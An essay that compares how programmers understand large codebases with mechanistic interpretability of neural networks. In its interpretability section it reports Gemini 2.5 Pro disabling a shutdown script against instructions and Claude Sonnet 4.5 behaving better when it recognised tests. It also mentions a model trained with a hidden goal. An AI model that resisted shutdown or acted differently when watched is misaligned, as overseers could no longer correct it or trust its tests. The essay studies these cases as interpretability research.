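Size can produce such a relationship even if ownership has no effect. Suppose one module has 1,000 lines, two minor owners and five faults, while another has 10,000 lines, 20 minor owners and 50 faults. The second has ten times as many faults, but both have five faults per 1,000 lines. Size can confound complexity metrics in the same way.

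Bird and colleagues may still be right about Microsoft. Seven projects are a small sample, and the effect might exist in a company, where managers move people between teams, but not in open-source projects, where maintainers review what strangers send. Other studies have mixed results. Rahman and Devanbu found that lines needing repair were less likely to have several authors, which suggests that having more people work on the same lines helps. Meneely and Williams found more faults in files that separate groups of developers had edited without otherwise working together. The number of contributors may matter less than whether they talk to each other or check each other's work.

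### Whether authorship measures knowledge

All of these measures assume that people know the code they wrote and don't know the rest. Avelino and colleagues checked this in two studies. In one, they asked the main developers of 67 projects about lists of top developers based on the authorship score, and 84 per cent agreed or partly agreed with the lists. In the other, they surveyed 159 developers about who maintained 654 files and compared the answers with the score. The score had a hit ratio of 62 per cent for the open-source projects and did about as well as counting commits.

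So the score is a fair guide to who looks after a file. But both checks compared it with developers' opinions about people, not with tests of what those people knew about the code. Researchers could test that knowledge by asking authors and non-authors the kind of questions Pennington asked about short fragments.

#### Reviewing

Reviewers learn about code without becoming its authors. Charles Keepax reviewed 310 commits for version 6.19, more than four a day, and Git credits all of them to other people. Torvalds himself rarely appears in Corbet's lists of the most active authors. An authorship score would therefore barely reflect his knowledge of the kernel's big picture, which he says he learned from looking at patches.

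Jabrayilzade and colleagues computed a truck factor that includes reviews and time spent in meetings about changes. The kernel's networking developers publish a review score, which is roughly the number of patches a person reviewed minus the number they posted. Review counts don't show how carefully people read. In Linux 6.19, 56 per cent of patches had a tag naming a reviewer, but the tag doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on the patch.

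#### Forgetting

The degree of authorship doesn't account for time. If a developer created a file in 2006 and nobody has changed it since, their score is still the original 4.391. Levy and Feitelson's interviewees doubted that people retain their knowledge of code even while they are working on it.

Orrei and colleagues, whose study of 1,011 projects Pilone and colleagues replicated, tried to allow for forgetting by giving recent contributions more weight than old ones. When they counted every changed line equally, 99.5 per cent of projects had a pony factor below 12. With the weighting, 99.3 per cent were below 7. Knowledge looks more concentrated when old contributions count for less, but the size of the difference depends on a guess, because nobody knows how fast developers forget.

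#### Changes that need little knowledge

Some changes require almost no knowledge of the code they touch. For Linux 7.0, Kees Cook introduced a new way for kernel code to request memory and changed thousands of existing requests to use it. Git blame attributes each line to the last person who changed it, even if that person doesn't know what the surrounding function does.

The authorship score works well for most such edits. If Carl makes one change to a file that someone else has also changed since it was created, his score is at most 3.235, below the threshold of 3.293. But if nobody has touched the file since Ann created it, his one change gives him 3.457 and lowers her score to 4.17. His score is 0.83 of hers, so he counts as an author. Someone who renames a function throughout a program can therefore become an author of files that nobody else has changed since they were created.

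AI tools also make the record harder to interpret. In Linux 7.0, contributors tagged 31 commits to show that they had used a coding tool, but Corbet believes many contributors leave the tag out.

#### Code that nobody knows

The authorship score can't identify code that nobody understands, because it only compares the people who have changed a file, and every file has at least one author. In Pilone and colleagues' sample, one person had written at least half of the surviving lines in 97 per cent of the folders that had gone five years without a change. That person may have left the project or forgotten the code, but this wouldn't change the pony factor. One of Levy and Feitelson's interviewees had code that people could still repair without understanding its philosophy, and such code could have several recent authors.

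The truck factor could also overstate the risk to a project like the kernel, where review is part of the process. A file with no remaining author would count as lost even if a maintainer had reviewed every change to it for ten years.

Even a perfect record of who knows each file would leave out knowledge about how files interact. In the library program, Ann and Ben know `late_fee` thoroughly, and Carl, who wrote the screens, has the same knowledge of `report_stolen`. The stolen-card fault remains because none of them knows that one function undoes what the other does.

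## Lost understanding: departed authors, legacy code and code written by AI

Suppose Ann and Ben leave the library. The code of `late_fee` is unchanged, and Git still lists them as its authors, but nobody can say why the fee stops at 600 pence. Peter Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers who leave take the essential part of the program with them.

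### Naur's argument

Naur started from the fact that a program matches some activity in the world, such as lending books, and that programmers have to modify it when the activity changes. To do this well, they have to see how the new demand resembles what the program can already do. He held that nobody can reduce this similarity to rules, just as nobody can write down criteria for recognising a face or a tune. He concluded that programmers can't fully write down the knowledge they most need, and that the code and its documents are by-products of that knowledge.

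He called the knowledge a theory, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur named three abilities of a programmer who has the theory of a program, and claimed that each goes beyond anything in the documents:

- They can explain how the program relates to the world. Ann can say which part of the library's work each line of `late_fee` handles, and which parts of that work the program ignores.
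- They can justify the program. Ann can say why the fee stops at 600 pence and why children pay less.
- They can respond well to a request for a change. If the library decides to charge for damaged books, Ann sees that the new charge resembles a late fee because it adds to a member's debt, but that the limit of 600 pence makes no sense for an expensive atlas.

Naur considered a program alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it. The program dies when that team breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. Its death becomes visible when nobody can respond intelligently to a request for a change. Newcomers can keep a program alive if they work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student learns by playing under a teacher. Naur thought that reading the code and documents was not enough, and that re-establishing a theory from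 the documentation alone was "strictly impossible". He advised a new team to throw away a dead program and solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more and might cost less.

### The compiler and the factory system

Naur's evidence was two cases he had seen himself or heard about from people involved. In one, group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, full documentation, a good deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A.

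When group B sent its plans for review, group A found that several of them did not use facilities that the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length. These plans relied instead on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. Group A spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but miscellaneous additions had made it ineffective.

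The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full time for years, starting while it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on their knowledge of the system and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders could easily solve.

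Good documents were not enough for the readers in these cases, but that doesn't show that documents can never be enough. Group B overlooked facilities that group A had described in writing, so it may have been short of time or skill. The fault-finders had years of practice that the site programmers lacked, and nobody compared them with people who had spent as long on the code without meeting its designers. Group A was also judging departures from its own design, and Naur doesn't report whether the patches would have caused faults or raised costs.

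Naur's claim of impossibility therefore depends on the argument about similarity, which leaves a gap. People can learn to recognise a face from photographs without written criteria or meeting the person, and a new team might similarly pick up a sense of a program's design by studying its code. Naur described revival as costly and likely to produce a theory that differs from the original. He also conceded that wholly dead programs would rarely need reviving, because a new team would usually have some knowledge of the old team's theory. This makes the strict claim hard to test, since a defender can always credit a successful takeover to leftover knowledge.

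### Written reasons and inherited programs

One reply to Naur is that authors could write down much more of the theory than they do. Ann could have put a comment above line 17 of `late_fee` saying that lifting the block is safe only as long as debt is the sole reason for one. The comment would have recorded the kind of assumption that Levy and Feitelson call unboxable. But Ann would have thought to write it only if she had imagined other reasons for a block, and the programmer who wrote `report_stolen` had no reason to open `late_fee` and see the comment.

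In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics argues that an attentive reader can recover part of a program's theory from traces in the program itself. In `late_fee`, such traces include the names and the way the function separates children from adults.

AI tools may also have given developers a new reason to write down what they know. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, who described turning their unwritten knowledge into the context and standards that guide an AI's work. Later human readers could use the same notes. But the survey relied on developers' own accounts, so it can't show whether the notes are complete or will be kept up to date.

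People also do useful work on programs whose authors they have never met. Koenemann and Robertson's participants changed an unfamiliar text formatter, and a developer studied by Murphy and colleagues mapped the memory management of NetBSD. Naur could answer that none of them had to maintain the program for ten years. But the NetBSD developer already knew how Unix systems manage memory. Much of the theory of one operating system seems to apply to another, so a newcomer who knows the field has less to rebuild than Naur's account suggests.

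### How fast developers forget

An author who stays can also lose the theory. Krüger and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, tried to measure how quickly this happens. They surveyed 60 open-source developers from ten projects and compared the answers with the projects' commit records. According to Chuniversiteit, a site that summarises software research, each developer chose a file they had worked on and answered questions about it from memory. One question was how many days pass before they remember only a file's structure and purpose, not its details.

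The researchers tested whether the answers fit the forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus developed in the nineteenth century. A common version is

R = e^(−t ÷ s)

where R is the share that a person still remembers, t is the time since they learned it and s is the strength of the memory. If s were 60 days, a developer would remember 61 per cent after a month, 37 per cent after two months and 14 per cent after four. The study estimated an average value of s for code and examined three things that might affect familiarity: how often the developer had edited the file, how much of its code was theirs, and whether they followed other people's changes to it. The first two mattered most.

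A survey of this kind measures how much people think they remember. In *What developers (care to) recall*, Krüger and Hebig interviewed developers of smaller systems and checked their answers. The developers rated their own knowledge lower after reflecting on the system, so ratings given before such reflection may be too high.

The developers considered a system's architecture and the intent of its code the most important things to remember, and how important they thought something was related to how well they recalled it. This gives mild support to Naur's account, because reasons and structure are closer to a theory than the details of the code are. A developer can relearn how a line works by rereading it, but can't recover a forgotten reason that way.

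### What projects lose when people leave

Naur thought of a theory as belonging to a team. Jorge Aranda developed a similar idea in his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, using field studies of software organisations. He proposed that teams coordinate and communicate to build a shared understanding of their goals, their plans and the state of the work, and that this is easier when people talk directly, work close together and have done so for some time. If he is right, a team that loses a programmer loses both her knowledge of the code and her knowledge of what each colleague was doing. Aranda's theory is hard to test because shared understanding is even harder to measure than one person's.

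In *Organizational volatility and its effects on software defects* (2010), Mockus looked for the effects of departures in one large project's defect records. Code was more likely to have customer-reported defects if people had recently left the organisation, and quality was lower close to a reorganisation. New arrivals made no apparent difference. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (2011) notes that this may be because newcomers start with simple tasks.

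Lost knowledge would explain this pattern, but so would other problems in the project. The missed deadlines and poor management that cause defects may also make people leave, and a reorganisation disrupts the work of those who stay.

*Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby, 2015), a replication on Google's Chrome browser, confirmed that folders had more defects after release if they had more changes, more co-owners or less expert developers. But when the analysis controlled for the number of co-owners, folders with more departures had fewer defects, and so did folders with more arrivals. Perhaps the people who stayed already knew the code well enough to take over, or those who left were seldom the ones who knew it best. One project on each side is too little evidence to settle whether departures usually harm code.

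Rigby and colleagues (2016) estimated how much knowledge a project could lose when developers left, but did not try to link the loss to defects. They counted files whose authors had left, and borrowed methods that financial firms use to estimate rare but serious losses. Projects sometimes lost several times their average amount, though simple estimates of the truck factor exaggerated the danger.

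### Trials of AI assistance

Most legacy code had an author who once understood it. When a person accepts an AI agent's code without studying it, there may never have been anyone who had its theory. Naur calls a program dead when the programmers who had its theory are gone, so his terms don't cover this case.

Qiao and colleagues had 15 students extend a web application first without Copilot and then with it, allowing 30 minutes for each addition. The students then answered eight questions worth 15 points in total, such as what would happen if someone deleted a certain block of code. With Copilot, they took 10.5 minutes instead of 21 on the first part of the task and passed 7.2 of the 13 automatic tests instead of 4.2. Their average comprehension score was 7.3 with Copilot and 7.9 without. Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher.

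One student passed all 13 tests, scored 5 points and described the work as copying and pasting the first solution Copilot gave. Ten of the 15 said Copilot hadn't helped them understand the application. The lower-scoring half spent 24 per cent of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8 per cent for the others, so reading an assistant's output doesn't seem to be enough to understand it.

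The study is too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The students may also have been more tired by the time they used Copilot, and nobody had asked them to understand the code. Students who wrote their additions without Copilot still lost almost half the points.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how using an AI assistant affects learning. Their 52 developers, mostly junior, had used Python for over a year but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The researchers randomly assigned them to write two small features with or without an AI assistant, then gave everyone a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company that published the results, reports average scores of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the others. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, a difference that could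 easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults, perhaps because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

The researchers also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
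| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69 per cent, about the same as those without AI. But they chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask for explanations may be better at learning anyway. Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* questions whether the trial proves the conclusion many readers drew, that AI makes people "slower and dumber". The trial doesn't show that AI made participants slower. It also tested knowledge of a new library a few minutes after first use, which is different from understanding a system after months of work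 on it.

Two other experiments asked people about code they had just produced. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students built a game similar to noughts and crosses. Those with the agent built a more complete game but did much worse on questions about their code. Among agent users, beginners' games were as good as experts', but the experts understood their code better.

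Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (*More Code, Less Understanding?*, 2026) had 69 people, 14 of them professional developers, work on one task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI. The median participant completed 84 per cent of the task with AI and 35 per cent without it. The median share of correct answers to questions about the code was 87.5 per cent with AI and 100 per cent without. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated that using AI lowered correct answers by about six percentage points per question, which is small compared with the gain in completed work. Among students writing a set of tests, however, the average score on the questions was 93 per cent without AI and 55 per cent with it.

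Some evidence points the other way. Qiao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yan and colleagues in which an assistant that attached short explanations to newly generated code helped people understand it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review that extends beyond programming, describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI guided and assessed them, and they improved a great deal. It also describes a study of about a thousand school pupils. Their practice answers in mathematics improved by 48 per cent with an AI tutor, but their later exam scores without it fell by 17 per cent. The results probably differ because of whether the person or the AI did the practising, but the review points out that researchers randomised the tools people used, not how people thought while using them.

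### Comprehension debt

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, use the term "comprehension debt" for the gap between the code that developers can produce with AI and the code they understand. They argue that the gap is easy to miss while the program works and the tests pass, but makes the code harder to repair or extend later. Meanwhile, developers get less practice, so they become less able to catch up.

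Balepur and colleagues found some evidence that programmers who build with an AI agent have more trouble when they later work on the code without it. They gave students 20 minutes to extend their own games without the agent. Students who had originally used the agent started from better code but did only slightly better than the others, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the original game. Qiao and colleagues cite a study of whole projects in which adopting an AI coding tool sped up work for only two months, but the increase in code complexity persisted.

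Alakmeh and colleagues' experiment suggests that the debt varies between developers. Their 21 students worked on an online shop with 247 files. About half used ChatGPT for the first task, and nobody used it for the second. Average comprehension was similar in the two groups, but the researchers found three kinds of developer. Some understood, planned and made their changes themselves. Others understood the ideas and made their own plan but relied on AI to carry it out. A third kind worked quickly with AI, struggled without it and understood little. Because the sample was small and the researchers derived these categories from the same data, the categories are best treated as a hypothesis for a larger study.

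antirez, the programmer who created the database Redis, sees no need for a person to understand every line. He points out that Torvalds largely stopped writing code early in the history of Linux and rarely reads patches line by line, but still has the design of the kernel in his head and decides its direction. In his view, an expert who directs AI agents has the same role, with the agents in place of the maintainers. He distinguishes this from simply typing a request and accepting the result. His view may be compatible with Naur's, since a theory of a program consists largely of its purpose, its reasons and its relation to the world. Someone who had decided that only the code for member records may block a member would have known what mattered about the stolen-card function without reading line 17.

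The comparison is weaker on the maintainers' side. Torvalds can trust a patch partly because a maintainer who knows that area has reviewed it and will have to maintain the result for years. An AI agent that begins a session with only the code and some notes is closer to Naur's group B. According to codepoetics, language models lack a theory of the program and so tend to extend it in odd ways, but are remarkably good at following the traces of a theory that its authors left in the code. If later models can explain, justify and modify a program as well as its authors could, a human owner may seldom need to build the understanding they lack. The owner would then depend on the model as Naur's site programmers depended on the fault-finders.

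The trials can't settle this dispute. They tested people soon after they had written the code, and several used models that are well out of date, such as GPT-4.1 (Balepur and colleagues) and GPT-4o (Alakmeh and colleagues). A better model would probably complete more of each task, giving its user less reason to read the code. In Naur's case, the extent of the compiler's decay became clear after about ten years, and no one has yet followed a program written mostly by AI for that long.

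## What partial understanding of software implies for interpreting neural networks

The AI models that write code are programs too, and nobody has ever had the theory of one. A neural network turns its input into numbers and runs them through a long series of calculations that depend on other numbers, called parameters. People design the form of the calculations, but an automatic training process sets the parameters, adjusting them repeatedly to improve the network's answers.

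Mechanistic interpretability research studies a trained network's parameters and the intermediate values it computes to try to work out how the network produces its answers. Chris Olah coined the term around 2020, while studying networks that recognise images. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe four current meanings of the term. The narrowest covers only work that identifies the causes of a network's output, and the broadest covers all research on interpreting AI.

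### Network features, superposition and circuits

At each stage of its calculations, a network produces a list of numbers called activations, and each place in the list is a neuron. A network would be easier to interpret if every neuron stood for one thing, such as a dog's snout in a picture, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

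Elhage and colleagues therefore look for network features, which are properties of the input that a network represents as directions in its activations. A direction is a particular mixture of neurons. They found it hard to define which properties count. If any function of the input counts, "a cat or a car" is as good a network feature as "a cat". Counting only properties that people understand would leave out any that a network has discovered and people haven't. They settled provisionally on the properties for which a large enough network would reliably reserve a neuron.

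A network can represent more network features than it has numbers to store them in, which is called superposition. In one experiment, a tiny network learned to store five features in two numbers by arranging their directions as a pentagon.

Suppose the library has such a network to sort members' emails into five subjects. Each subject has an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the pentagon to one corner, and an email about that subject produces two numbers, the coordinates of the arrow's tip. To check whether a subject is present, the network measures how far the email's point lies along that subject's arrow. For an email about one subject, this is the cosine of the angle between the arrow for the email's subject and the arrow being checked.

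| Subject | Angle of its arrow | Reading for an email about an overdue book | Reading for an email about a book both overdue and damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue book | 0° | 1 | 0.19 |
| Lost card | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Damaged book | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Room booking | 216° | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| Complaint | 288° | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The network reads the first email correctly if it ignores any value below about a half. The second email contains two subjects, and their arrows add up to one that points at "lost card", which the email never mentions. Superposition therefore works well only if the network's features rarely occur together.

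A circuit is a group of network features, with the parameters that connect them, that carries out a task. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a language model that predicts "B" when given "ABABA". One part of the circuit locates an earlier A, and another identifies what came after it. They point out that a full account would also have to explain how the model detects the repeating pattern and gets from the earlier B to its prediction.

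Most interpretability research has covered fragments of neural networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) concludes that finding features and circuits helps us understand a network but does not explain it as a whole.

### Networks as compiled programs

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared their work to the way a programmer might "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code". Compiling `late_fee` into a binary, a file of machine code, removes the comments and usually the names. Someone who has only the binary sees instructions such as "multiply the number stored here by the number stored there", and has to work out that the first number is the delay in days and the second is the daily rate.

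Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a note from 2022, spelled out the parallels.

| Reverse engineering a program | Interpreting a network |
|---|---|
| Machine code | Parameters |
| The processor that runs it | The network's architecture, the fixed form of its calculations |
| The contents of memory | Activations |
| A variable | A neuron, or a direction |

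Olah argues that nobody can understand a neural network by trying every input, since even a 20-word email drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10⁸⁰ forms. Programmers avoid this problem by reading the code, a finite description of what the program does with any input. A network's parameters are also a finite description. But readers can't understand an instruction like y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y represent, so Olah concludes that researchers first have to find the network's equivalent of variables.

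He thinks this matters more than finding modules. A program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables would be "terrifying". The naming experiments are consistent with this, though they didn't test it. Hofmeister's developers were slower when every variable had a single-letter name, but each letter still stood for one thing, whereas in the pentagon each of the two numbers carries part of several meanings.

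The largest language models already had hundreds of billions of parameters in 2022. Olah's answer to the problem of size was that a compiled operating system can also be very large, and people can often understand one eventually. The evidence from Linux supports only a weak version of this claim. Even with the source code, nobody knows the whole kernel, but people can answer most particular questions about it given time and the right maintainer. A reader who could get through the kernel in six years would need nearly 14,000 years to get through 100 billion parameters at the same rate.

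### Enumerative safety

Enumerative safety is the plan of listing every network feature in a model and checking that none is dangerous. Elhage and colleagues considered it the most promising way to show that a network won't do certain harmful things, and to catch dangers that nobody had thought to look for. They were interested in superposition largely because it obstructs this plan. Under superposition, a list of neurons is not a list of network features.

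The plan also assumes that network features are all there is to find. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* argues that weak versions of this idea are probably true but the strong version the plan needs probably isn't.

The library program suggests another problem that would remain even with a perfect list. Someone who checked the program's functions one at a time would pass both `late_fee` and `report_stolen`, because the stolen-card fault comes from combining them. If a model's harmful behaviour can arise from combinations of harmless network features, researchers would have to check the combinations too, and a million features make about 500 billion pairs.

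### The argument from software

The research on programmers suggests a reason to think that nobody needs a complete list. Neither Olah nor Elhage and colleagues make this argument, which runs as follows:

1. People rely on, repair and extend programs that nobody understands as a whole.
2. They manage this by dividing the knowledge among many people, using code through its interface (a description of what it takes and returns), running tests, and reading only what a task requires.
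3. People can do the same, or something equivalent, with neural networks.
4. Therefore people can rely on, repair and extend neural networks that nobody understands as a whole.

The Linux kernel alone would establish the first premise. But people rely on faulty programs partly because they can usually repair the damage afterwards. The argument doesn't cover a system whose first serious failure would be too harmful to allow.

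The second premise accurately describes what programmers do, but the evidence that this practice keeps systems safe is weaker. The programmers Koenemann and Robertson studied read only what seemed relevant, and they missed interactions between distant parts of a 636-line program. Tests of `late_fee` would not reveal the stolen-card fault.

The third premise is the most doubtful, and its four methods fare differently.

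A kernel maintainer can ask the author of a patch why it works as it does. The people who trained a network can explain the data and the training method, but not why a particular parameter has its value, because nobody chose it. In Naur's terms, they have a theory of the training but not of the resulting program. Researchers could still specialize in part of a network, but they would first have to find a part that they can study separately.

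**Interfaces.** Programmers divide a system into modules and intend them to be separate, even if the actual dependencies turn out to be messier, as Bowman and Holt found in Linux. Training a neural network involves no such plan. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) note in their AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that models often keep much of their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. By contrast, removing `send_letter` from the library program would stop the letters.

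**Tests.** A network may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas `late_fee` charges the same fee whether or not anyone is testing it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers want. The rate of this behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic's researchers found the direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

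**Selective reading.** The same case is good evidence for this method, since the researchers repaired their test by understanding only one direction. Nanda's team had a similar success without looking inside a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a setting where it would shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. From its written reasoning, they guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

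In both cases, the researchers were investigating a behaviour they already suspected. To repair a fault, a developer has to find one place in the code, but to show that a program has no faults of a certain kind, they have to rule out every place. Programmers have shortcuts for some of these claims. Searching for every line that sets `member.blocked` takes seconds and doesn't require understanding the rest of the program. This works because the program uses one name for one value. A network has no such names, and because of superposition, even a feature researchers have found may share its numbers with features they haven't found.

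So the argument from software is fairly strong for repairing and extending networks, but not for showing that a network is safe. Kästner and Crook similarly argue from the philosophy of science, in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, that explaining a system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, which safety requires us to understand. They recommend mechanistic interpretability, provided researchers coordinate their discoveries as biologists do.

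### Labelling network features and finding circuits

Labelling network features is a version of concept assignment, because in both cases people combine clues with their knowledge of the world to match human concepts to a mechanism. Tracing a circuit resembles feature location. Olah's note doesn't mention either field, and neither comparison holds in every respect.

| | In a program | In a neural network |
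|---|---|---|
| Where the concept came from | The programmer had it in mind | Training produced it, and people may have no word for it |
| Clues to its meaning | Names, comments, layout and calls | The inputs that activate it, and the effects of changing it |
| Who can confirm a label | The author or a maintainer | Nobody, so researchers have to experiment |
| Comparing runs with and without a behaviour | Some functions run only when the behaviour occurs | Most parts compute something for every input |
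| Removing the part responsible | The behaviour usually stops | Other parts may make up for the loss |

A neuron's label can look convincing and be wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 paper on the language model BERT, in which researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron and found a clear pattern. When they used a different set of sentences, the same neuron responded most strongly to another kind of sentence.

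Researchers can also start from a concept and look for it in the network, which is closer to top-down comprehension. They often use a probe, a small program that learns to detect a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate the difference with block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might reconstruct the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represented the word.

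Neural networks are much easier to experiment on than programmers, because researchers can change any activation and observe the result as often as they like. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), suggests replacing a feature's real activations with the ones its label predicts. If the label is right, the model should perform as well as before. Researchers can't run the same test on a programmer's account of what `late_fee` means.

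The circuits researchers find depend on the examples they choose, just as the results of software reconnaissance depend on its scenarios. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in which DeepMind's researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

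### How much understanding to aim for

Gao thinks researchers should still try to understand networks fully, for two reasons. First, understanding makes it easier to distinguish explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, for example that a model is cooperating or that it is only pretending to. He compares testing a network from outside to debugging with print statements, where the programmer learns a little from each run and builds up a misleading picture. A debugger would reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Second, future AI systems will probably be very different from present ones, and an understanding of why a safety method works is more likely to carry over to them than the method itself.

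He also argues that the field is making measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. With 64 channels per head, the circuit had more than 1,500 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and says that a person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day. However, the team trained new models for this purpose instead of interpreting existing ones, and a randomly chosen neuron in these models is far harder to interpret than the neurons in the circuits. Every existing method also scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that Gao and his colleagues can devise.

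Full understanding is a long way off even for very small networks. *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post, presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers had not yet interpreted.

One reply to Gao is that the goal is unattainable because reality is very detailed, AI models absorb much of that detail, and no person could hold it all. A person might instead learn only the detail that a particular question requires, as the kernel's maintainers do. But to be sure of the answer, the person would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it. The stolen-card fault illustrates this problem.

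Nanda's team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team says the field's successes came from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding", and it now chooses an objective task that stands in for a safety problem and tries the simplest methods first. It doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Nanda told him that probes are boring but work, and that people will need several methods that each add some confidence.

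The team's experience partly explains this change. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to undo superposition by rewriting a network's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. The researchers judged their progress by how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals, but later decided that they couldn't say what a given error meant for understanding. Many complexity metrics have a similar problem, because they are easy to compute but hard to connect to what people understand. The researchers learned more from practical tasks, where the autoencoders were good at turning up things nobody had thought to look for but often worse than simpler methods at finding something specific.

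This approach is close to the as-needed strategy and has the same weakness, which is that it works best on problems researchers know about. Nanda's team acknowledges the related danger that a task can stop representing the real goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do well on a test but miss any serious deception.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are more sceptical of the whole effort. They argue that a network is a complex system, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following each molecule. A large model's parameters take up terabytes, and they doubt anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If a short explanation existed, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. Any summary would also leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers are. They recommend studying larger patterns of activity across many neurons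 and controlling those patterns directly.

Software weakens the first part of this argument. No paragraph explains the Linux kernel either, but thousands of people can each explain some of it, and an explanation doesn't have to fit in one person's memory to be useful. The point about rare cases still holds. Someone who knew only that the library program "charges members for late books and blocks those who owe too much" would know what it does on most days but nothing about the stolen card. Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative has this problem too, since a large-scale pattern is also a summary.

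They describe the practical returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent", which is too strong. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) gives counterexamples, including better designs for some language and image models that came from discoveries about how networks work. The repair of Anthropic's test is another counterexample. None of these is evidence that researchers could show a model to be safe.

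### When machines do the interpreting

AI assistants might understand what no person can. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training them to interpret networks on tasks they could do well only if they understood the network, while keeping the results useful to people. An assistant could examine far more of a network than any team of researchers, and many assistants could divide the network among themselves.

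A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about a network's activations in ordinary language. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, warns that such tools may hallucinate, for example by reporting that a model was thinking about being evaluated when nothing in its activations represented that. The post argues that such a tool is a learned interface, which may be useful without helping anyone understand the mechanism.

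The comparison with software is only partly reassuring. Torvalds also relies on maintainers who know things he doesn't, but anyone who doubts one of them can read the code. If an AI assistant reports that a network contains nothing dangerous, a person who can't read the network has no comparable way to check.

Researchers could test the AI assistants on networks whose hidden properties they already know. In an experiment that Nanda's team cites, Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers, who hadn't been told the goal, to find it. Passing the same test would show that an AI assistant can find the kinds of goals people know how to train into a model, but a goal that nobody intended might take a different form.
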